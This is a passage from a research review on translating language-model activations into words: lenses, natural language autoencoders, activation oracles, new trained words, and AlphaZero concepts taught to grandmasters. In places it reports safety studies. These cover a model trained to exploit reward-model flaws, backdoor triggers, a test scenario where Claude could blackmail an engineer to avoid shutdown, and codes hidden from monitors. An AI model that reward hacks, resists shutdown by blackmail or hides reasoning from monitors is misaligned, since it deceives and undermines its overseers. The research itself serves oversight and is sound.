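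This matters for the paper's suggestion that language models may reason mainly in words because producing words is all they can do. If so, a state that has no words for it could influence grammar, spelling or line breaks, but would rarely serve as a step in flexible reasoning. The main reasoning test doesn't show whether this is true, because the researchers chose its 50 questions so that each intermediate concept had a one-token name. A direct test would be to take an SAE feature that is hard to describe, swap it for another, and see whether the model's conclusions change.

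### Concepts longer than one token

Many ordinary concepts are missing from the lens because their names are too long to fit in one token. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". Nanda doubts that concepts and tokens match one to one. For example, a model that reads numbers digit by digit could still have a direction for twenty-two.

The researchers tried two extensions. The first, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get μ_w, then calculated

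t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

μ is the average over all the passages, Σ describes how the activations vary together, and λI is a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates passages about to continue with w from the others. On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well whether the unspoken concept was one token long or four, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the concept's name got longer. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

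The template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and some words appear in its readings where they are irrelevant. It also needs a list of words in advance. The second extension, the oracle lens, removes that restriction by training one model to propose phrases and another to turn each phrase into a direction. In a conversation about a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it produced "this dosage be toxic" before Haiku 4.5 had replied. Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance, but this figure is not comparable with the 10% for the J-space because it was measured after a rescaling that makes all directions vary equally.

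Both extensions still build every direction from language. To make a template, someone has to write passages that lead up to a word, which is impossible for a concept that has no word. The oracle could at best describe such a concept by combining phrases for related concepts.

What the lens can show depends on the model's vocabulary. Some of Qwen's tokens are whole Chinese phrases, including 什么意思 ("what meaning"). Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found this token and three like it in the lens when the model read ambiguous text, such as crossword clues or a line that might be prose or poetry. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens' directions, the model more often missed a pun or stopped rhyming. But deleting the directions had little effect, and they tested only a few prompts, chosen because the tokens were prominent in them. If the finding holds up, the model has a state that represents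 something like the need to work out what a sentence means. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have this state too, though a lens made from single tokens could not show it in them.

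## Training a second model to put activations into text

A lens turns an activation into a list of words or short phrases, and the reader has to guess how they fit together. Researchers can instead train a second model to read the activation and write a paragraph about it. A paragraph can combine ordinary words in new ways, which would be necessary to describe an unfamiliar state. The paragraph is hard to check because nobody has a correct description to compare it with.

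In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) score a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. The method comes from Anthropic, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but the code in the middle is a passage of English instead of a list of strengths. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study:

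- The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z. It reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where one token's list of numbers would normally go.
- The reconstructor turns z back into an estimate of h. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final adjustment learned in training.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

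They then train the two parts together to minimise the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, and the average is over activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer samples for them. They first scale every activation to length 1, so the test ignores any information in its overall length.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words one at a time, and the error can't be backpropagated through those choices. For open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation h, and each description z gets a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖². If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, training makes the one with an error of 0.20 more likely and the one with an error of 0.30 less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the warm start helps keep the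 text readable.

The measure of success is the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives 0.3–0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6–0.8.

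### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the model was using this plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

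Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and pushed the activation to match, odd answers increased more than after a random push. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output, since all three would respond to the push in the same way.

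The descriptions are much more accurate about themes than about specifics. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not contain. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) suggests one reason, which is that the verbalizer may often fill in details that the activation does not hold. In its study of a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

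An NLA can also find a concept that an SAE's dictionary lacks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing test on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the motive without seeing the data that had instilled it. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the idea of exploiting a reward model, but the SAE had features only for individual habits.

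The researchers had trained both tools on generic text, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the supposed flaws. Some of what it wrote may have come from that knowledge instead of from the activation. "Reward-model bias" is also a phrase people already use, so the test shows that an NLA can go beyond a fixed dictionary, but not that it can describe a state that people have no words for.

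The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but never the reward model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B. When concepts were injected at layer 12, an NLA trained on layer 24 identified them more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24. A concept missing from one layer's descriptions may therefore be easy to describe at another. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once improved the results.

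### The part that the text does not recover

A variance explained of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variation unexplained. This remainder might contain states without words, but much of it may have ordinary causes. The descriptions are short, under 500 tokens in Anthropic's NLAs and at most 150 in Bazzani and Mossing's, so they must leave things out. Training was also incomplete, and each doubling of the number of training steps raised the variance explained by roughly the same amount. Some of the variation may also be noise, meaning the model doesn't use it.

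Some of the information that the descriptions omit can certainly be expressed in words. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the descriptions became better early in training at revealing when a book was written and what technique the model might be using on a mathematics problem, then became worse at both with further training, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions replaced facts useful to a reader with facts more useful for rebuilding the activation.

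Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a backdoor, a planted trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it. However, the trigger could be an ordinary phrase, in which case words for it exist and the model lacks access to the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are uncertain whether an NLA would find such a state.

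A state with no natural-language counterpart could also be in the explained part of the variance. An activation is determined by the text that came before it, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that computed it. If a description quoted the whole text, the reconstructor could in principle recompute the activation exactly. The fraction of variance explained would then be 1, but the reader would learn nothing about what the activation represents.

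The length limit keeps an NLA from quoting long texts in full, but a short quotation is enough to reconstruct much of an activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it explained 64% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's activations. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, and it reached 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the usual kind. If a state with no name in natural language responds to something in the last few words, an NLA can "explain" it by repeating those words.

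The amount of the model's activity that lacks words could therefore be larger or smaller than the remainder. Researchers could learn more by testing what shrinks the remainder and whether the model needs it. To test the second, they could add the remainder back to the reconstruction, as Engels and colleagues did with SAE error, and measure how much the model's predictions improve.

| Possible content of the remainder | Effect of longer descriptions or more training | Effect of adding it back |
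|---|---|---|
| Detail left out for length | Longer descriptions shrink it | Predictions improve |
| Patterns the NLA has not yet learned to describe | More training shrinks it | Predictions improve |
| Noise | Little change | Little change |
| States without words | Little change, unless the NLA finds a code or quotation for them | Predictions improve |

The last row could still include describable states that this verbalizer can't decode, so researchers would also need to look for them with other methods.

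### Whether the text means what it seems to mean

The loss depends only on how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from a description, so the text doesn't have to mean the same thing to a human reader. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested their finished NLAs for hidden codes by altering the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Condensing them to two or three sentences reduced it substantially, as expected when information is lost.

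*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how much rewording the descriptions changes the reconstructions of a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. A typical paraphrase by another model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the description of an unrelated conversation did, and shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. The reconstructor thus relies somewhat on word order but hardly at all on a code hidden in the choice of words.

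These tests would miss a code that depends on the meaning of phrases rather than their exact wording. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "formal legal style" when a certain nameless state was strong, even in texts unrelated to law. The reconstructor might produce nearly the same activation from a paraphrase such as "the register of a contract", so the description would pass the test even though a reader would take it literally and be wrong.

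Zhang and Turner show that activations can be reconstructed from descriptions that are mostly false. For the warm start, they asked Claude for false statements related to each passage. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one with an ordinary warm start. A language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word correctly, which may account for much of the success. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

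In the same study, reinforcement learning removed text that carried no information for the reconstructor. When every warm-start summary ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer dropped the statement within 100 training steps. Reinforcement learning can still keep words that mislead people.

Denamganaï also tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a correct description from a slightly wrong one. It ranked the correct description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one claim made false, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test assumed that the NLA's own description was true, and it covered only claims that one can check against the conversation. Claims about what the model is thinking would be harder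 to check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction slightly more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the text would produce the same ranking, since true claims about a text tend to be closest to it. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of that description may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

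Changing the reconstructor can expose a private code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose true content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the two models in each NLA came to rely on false words as signals. With a reconstructor that had not been trained on their output, the share of these false words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. In the released Qwen NLA, only about 2% of specific claims detectably affected the reconstruction when changed, though Dingeto considers this a lower bound because the test often misses real effects.

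### Training on questions with known answers

Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations. In LatentQA, by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, an instruction gives a conversation a known property, such as that the assistant will bring up quantum mechanics. The trained model receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about that property. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a more diverse set of tasks. These models also worked in settings unlike the training data, and matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests.

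The main advantage over an NLA is that researchers can ask about what interests them instead of waiting for it to appear in a description. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that these methods can learn only from cases where researchers already know what an activation encodes, and must generalise to all others. Some training tasks avoid labels by having the model reproduce the text that preceded the activation, but this teaches it to recover words from the input, not to interpret a state that has no word.

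An oracle is therefore poorly suited to a state without words, because nobody can supply correct answers about the state's meaning or name it in a question. An oracle might still respond to a broad question such as "What is unusual here?", but a fluent answer would be hard to trust. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned an NLA's verbalizer into an oracle, rewording a question shifted its scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason about memorable brand names. The researchers found such made-up answers harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like.

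### Whether the descriptions go beyond the input text

A second model could produce a good description by inferring the input text and commenting on that. Millicent Li and colleagues studied this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). According to Denamganaï's summary of their results, a model could solve the existing tests from the input text alone. The second model's descriptions also often contained facts from its own training instead of facts encoded in the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their quantitative tests.

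Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that Qwen3-8B represents but does not report. They had it guess the age of a blog post's writer, the historical period of a piece of prose, or the native language of someone writing an essay in English, after removing texts that gave the answer away. Qwen guessed either from the text or from an NLA's descriptions of a few of Qwen's activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

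This suggests that the activations held information that Qwen could not express in its answers, even though words for it exist, such as "Korean" and "Japanese". It is weaker evidence that the information was absent from the text, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so much of the information could be inferred from it. The verbalizer may also have learned to make inferences that Qwen does not make.

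Injection gives clearer evidence that an NLA reads the activation. When Bazzani and Mossing injected a concept while Qwen read a document that gave no hint of it, the NLA could name the concept. But all 58 of their concepts had names. A harder test would be to inject an SAE feature that nobody has managed to describe, in many different documents, and check whether the NLA keeps producing the same unusual phrase. In informal trials reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), by Lin and Chanin, a verbalizer given only an SAE feature's direction sometimes produced a passable description. The reconstructor, given a feature's existing label, rarely produced anything close to the feature's direction. Lin and Chanin suspect a flaw in that second procedure, so the result does not show that the labels were wrong.

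### Translating a state or simulating a person

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes two ways a second model might learn to answer questions from a first model's internal state. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera, and researchers train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault. The reporter might become a direct translator, which answers according to what the system's internal state represents, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and answers with that. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

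A model that translates activations and a model that predicts what a person would say give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly, so training on those cases does not favour the translator. This problem applies to LatentQA and activation oracles because people or their instructions determine the correct answers. An oracle could do well in training by learning what someone would say about the conversation.

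An NLA begins as a simulator because its warm start uses Claude's guesses, based on the text, about what a model would be thinking. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed, whether or not a person would have written them. The verbalizer can therefore earn a reward for mentioning something that people would overlook, but also for an ordinary summary of the text, which contains a lot of information about the activation.

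When an NLA describes a model's suspicions, it is hard to tell whether the description reflects the model's activations or only what a reader would infer from the prompt. Anthropic's safety tests include a scenario in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In cases where Opus 4.6 voiced no suspicion, an NLA's description still included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. A person reading the blackmail scenario might also think it looked constructed, so a simulator could produce the same sentence. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that pushing the model's activations toward or away from the idea of being tested changed how often the descriptions mentioned it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference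 between tests and real conversations, but argue that it might represent artificial-looking prompts or the format of a test. "Suspicion of being tested" may then be only the nearest familiar phrase for a somewhat different state.

The auditing result is stronger evidence for translation. Someone who read an omelette recipe that included chocolate would be unlikely to think of flaws in reward models, yet the descriptions mentioned them. Denamganaï proposes a more general test that creates two different internal states while the model processes the same text. A simulator with access only to the text would give the same description for both, so a description that changed appropriately would have to depend on the activation.

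Passing that test would not guarantee that an NLA can adequately describe a state with no natural-language counterpart. The best translation might be a long passage, or a familiar word with a warning that it fits only roughly. An NLA has little room for a long passage, and its loss rewards a warning only if the warning helps the reconstructor. The NLA could therefore describe such a state with a confident, ordinary phrase that gives readers no sign that anything is missing.

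## Coining new words and teaching people machine concepts

If no existing phrase fits an internal state, people can invent a word for it, as English speakers did with "doomscrolling". A new word makes a concept easier to mention, but someone still has to learn what it means. Researchers have tried teaching new words to language models and a machine's concepts to people.

### Training a new word

The list of numbers that a token starts with is called its embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new token to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only that token's embedding. The rest of the model stayed frozen. They trained one word for each concept in three steps:

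1. They took 700 ordinary questions and added "Give me a ~c answer" to each, where ~c stands for the new token.
2. They paired chosen responses with rejected ones. A stronger model wrote the chosen responses by following an instruction such as "Answer in a single sentence", and the rejected responses were typical of Gemma.
3. They gave ~c the embedding of an existing word, "accurate" or "single", and adjusted it to make the chosen responses more probable.

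Let r(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of a response y. The loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r is

L = −log σ(β[r(y_c) − r(y_r)]) − log σ(β r(y_c))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. This is the version in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, which applies the method to Mistral 7B. The original paper prints a plus sign where this version subtracts the untrained model's preference.

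The first term rewards the embedding for favouring the chosen response over the rejected one. The second rewards it for making the chosen response more probable than before, so training can't succeed by making both responses improbable. With β = 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39. If training raises the log probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the loss falls to 0.15. If the log probabilities instead fall by 10 and 30, the difference between the changes is still 20, but the second term raises the loss to 2.15.

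Hewitt and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the new word closes:

score = (result with the new word − usual result) / (result in the training data − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence training responses averaged 1.2. Using the new word closed 98% of that gap on 100 new questions. The average across seven concepts was 92%, compared with 70% when training with a simpler loss that used only the chosen responses.

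Examples in the prompt can also teach a word, much as they taught labels in Ji-An's experiments. On average across five of the concepts, Gemma closed 46% of the gap with ten examples and 101% with the trained words. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, closed 96% of the gap from examples alone.

### Why the nearest words are a poor guide

The simplest way to interpret a trained embedding is to find the ordinary words whose embeddings are most similar. An older experiment shows why this is unreliable. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied prompt tuning, a method that trains a short sequence of embeddings to make a frozen model perform a task. They added a second term to the usual loss ℓ:

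ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · dist(p, text)

This term pulls the learned prompt p toward a text chosen in advance, and γ sets how hard it pulls. The 62 chosen texts had nothing to do with the tasks and included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. Across five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, the words nearest to the learned prompts overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% on average, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. For judging film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. A prompt could therefore sort reviews correctly while its nearest words described a different task.

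Khashabi and colleagues searched for such prompts, so their result doesn't show how often the nearest words mislead. But the effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts.

Later work found unintended mismatches between what a learned vector does and the words nearest to it. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), a token trained to produce French answers was nearest to the word "French", but a token trained to combine two behaviours was near no recognisable words. This was expected, because training started the second token at zero and pushed it away from the other trained tokens. Its function can still be described by the word "and". *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that vectors added in early and middle layers improved a model's performance even though they pointed to no clear set of words. Vectors in late layers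 pointed to words about contrast and reconsideration but worked less well. Nearby words may therefore be an unreliable guide to whether a learned vector has a simple description or how well it works.

### Asking the model for a definition

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what its new words meant. They used twelve prompts, such as one asking it to describe ~c responses, and supplied the opening words of each answer so that Gemma would not avoid the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the answers into one instruction. The researchers also asked Gemma for synonyms.

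A fluent definition may be wrong, so the researchers tested each one with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the definition or synonym and checked whether Gemma still behaved the same way. The scores below use the same formula as before.

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
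| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the definitions worked nearly as well as the new words, but the definition for "like" failed. About 9% of the words in Gemma's answers were "like" when it was given the new word, compared with about 3% when it followed the definition. This difference measures how much of the learned meaning the model failed to put into words.

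Even 32% may be too high. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its definition partly on how often Gemma used "like" when answering the questions. Gemma's own descriptions mostly concerned "a single, focused thought", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". These are all close in meaning to "single", the word whose embedding was used to initialize the new token, so Gemma's descriptions may reflect that starting point instead of what training added.

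The researchers produced the training responses by telling a model to use the word "like" as much as possible. That instruction fully describes the concept, so this failure doesn't show that the concept lacks words. Gemma had learned the behaviour without gaining access to the description.

The score of 127% for wrong answers shows a weakness in the test. The training responses contained factual errors or other serious flaws, but Gemma's definition specifies things like a randomly selected word or a string of random characters. A judge scoring only how wrong an answer is will give both kinds high marks. A stricter test would also check whether a judge can distinguish answers produced by the definition from those produced by the word.

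A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to follow even a correct definition. To rule this out, researchers can give the same model the instruction that produced the training data. Park and colleagues did this with two new words for Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word closed 95.5%. For answers suitable for children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word closed 69.2%. When a model follows the original instruction this well, a definition that fails is probably a bad one.

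When Park and colleagues asked Mistral about the child-friendly word, it sometimes invented words, such as "Poornessily", which it explained as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". They suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new token, which had never appeared in the model's training responses. The explanation is ordinary English, so "Poornessily" is not evidence of a concept that people lack.

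### The word "lack"

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained on single-sentence answers. Gemma's reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and similar words. The etymology was false, but "lack", which had looked like a mistake, did shorten answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training data's average. The same phrase reduced the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4.

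A machine-only synonym is a word that people see as unrelated to another word but that has a similar effect on models. "Unrivaled" is a milder example, since asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it flatter the user.

The odd phrasing alone does not explain the shorter answers. When the researchers asked for a "record" answer, another of Gemma's suggested synonyms, the answers still averaged 42.8 sentences. "Statement" reduced the average to 7.0, so by this measure a synonym that people would understand worked better than "lack".

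The new word may convey more than length, however. Columbia University's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that both "lack" and the new word give Gemma's answers a terse tone, which a plain request for a single sentence does not. When asked for a tiramisu recipe using "lack", Gemma wrote little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." If the new word means something like "as curt as possible", then "single-sentence", the researchers' name for it, was the less accurate label.

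People can still make sense of "lack", since a "lack answer" could be read as an answer with most things missing. Google made both of the models that responded to the word, so the effect may not extend to other developers' models. But the case does show that researchers who judge descriptions only by how sensible they sound will discard some that work.

### A concept with no ready word

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a concept that has no ordinary name. It covers responses whose average log probability per byte under Gemini is at least 0.03 higher than that of a reference response to the same question. The phrase "more probable under Gemini" defines the concept exactly but doesn't describe what such a response looks like. A person trying to write one would need to check each attempt with Gemini.

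They trained this word, "likely", alongside words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. When they asked for a likely answer, 67% of responses met the definition, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. But the other combinations make this result harder to interpret:

| New words in the request | Short | More numbers | More probable under Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
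| "short" | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| "likely" | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| "numerical" | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| "numerical" and "likely" | 4% | 77% | 24% |

The word trained for short answers produced probable responses slightly more often than "likely", the word trained for probable ones, so "likely" may mostly mean "short". The last two rows suggest that it also means something more, because adding "likely" to a request for numbers raised the share of probable responses from 10% to 24% without making the answers shorter. Part of this gain may come from the answers containing fewer numbers, since the share of responses with more numbers fell from 97% to 77%.

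The researchers' plug-in results cover only the seven simple concepts in the earlier table. They leave out Gemma's own definition of "likely", which would be the most interesting one to test because the researchers had no simple instruction to compare it with.

### Words for directions that nobody has described

*Understanding AI from the Inside* observes that most interpretability research focuses on concepts people can readily understand. Nearly all the new words coined so far also stand for such concepts. The researchers used an English instruction to create the training responses. Success therefore shows that a model can compress a known concept into one embedding and sometimes describe it afterwards, but not that the method works for a concept nobody can state.

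Some variants depend even more on existing descriptions. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains an embedding on definitions of a concept instead of on responses that show it. With the token for "hallucinations" (false statements that a model makes up), the model hallucinated more when the prompt asked for hallucinations and less when the prompt ruled them out. Because the method needs written definitions, it can't be used for a state that has no description.

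Training on responses avoids this problem. To coin a word for an SAE feature that nobody has managed to describe, researchers could amplify the feature, use the resulting text as the chosen responses, and use the model's normal text as the rejected ones. They would then check that the new word activates the feature, since its embedding might produce the same text without doing so. If the word passed, they could ask the model to define it and run the plug-in test. None of the studies described here did this. The approach would fail for a feature with no visible effect on the text, and the word would capture what the feature causes but not which inputs activate it.

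Freezing the rest of the model keeps the new meaning confined to the new word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) instead trained all 120 billion parameters of a model on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave in contexts marked by a new token but behave well elsewhere. They then trained it to give risky advice in contexts marked by the token. Without the token, it gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. But prompts resembling those used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to models of other sizes.

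### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how four chess grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from example positions. AlphaZero learned chess on its own, without human games, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

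To find concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior ones it had considered. They looked for a direction with few non-zero entries that was more strongly present in the preferred continuation at every step, or more weakly present if the plan was to avoid something. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, since these were more likely to involve advanced ideas. Two filters followed:

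- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on new ones. It had to start out agreeing with the full version's choice of move less than 20% of the time. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from AlphaZero's activations on its own games and from its activations on human games. They kept the direction only if its own games gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1%.

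Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. The novelty test measures whether a direction appears in AlphaZero's activations on human games, so it could label an idea new when grandmasters already know it but it rarely comes up in their games.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

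| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king. This lets White later trade the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad exchange. The grandmaster at first missed this plan and those in all the other puzzles for the same concept, then solved two of the four new puzzles.

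Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes one concept that a grandmaster did not seem to learn, which involves giving up material for space. It also reports that in the final phase grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

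The evidence is still thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each concept counts as one observation, those results and that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but this would be much less certain.

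It's also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed them to look for surprising moves in general. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, lessons about a concept worked better than lessons from random positions, but the grandmaster study had no such comparison. Testing some grandmasters on a different concept from the one they studied would have shown whether they had learned the concept itself or just to look for surprising moves.

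Schut and colleagues, who found the concepts, had difficulty putting them into words. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify. They add that any description will resemble existing concepts because it uses words for existing ideas, so a truly new concept may need a new term. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned something from examples that the available descriptions did not convey.

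The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien, because it kept only those that another program could learn from examples. Some of the rejected concepts may have been useless or specific to a single position, and others may have been too hard to teach.

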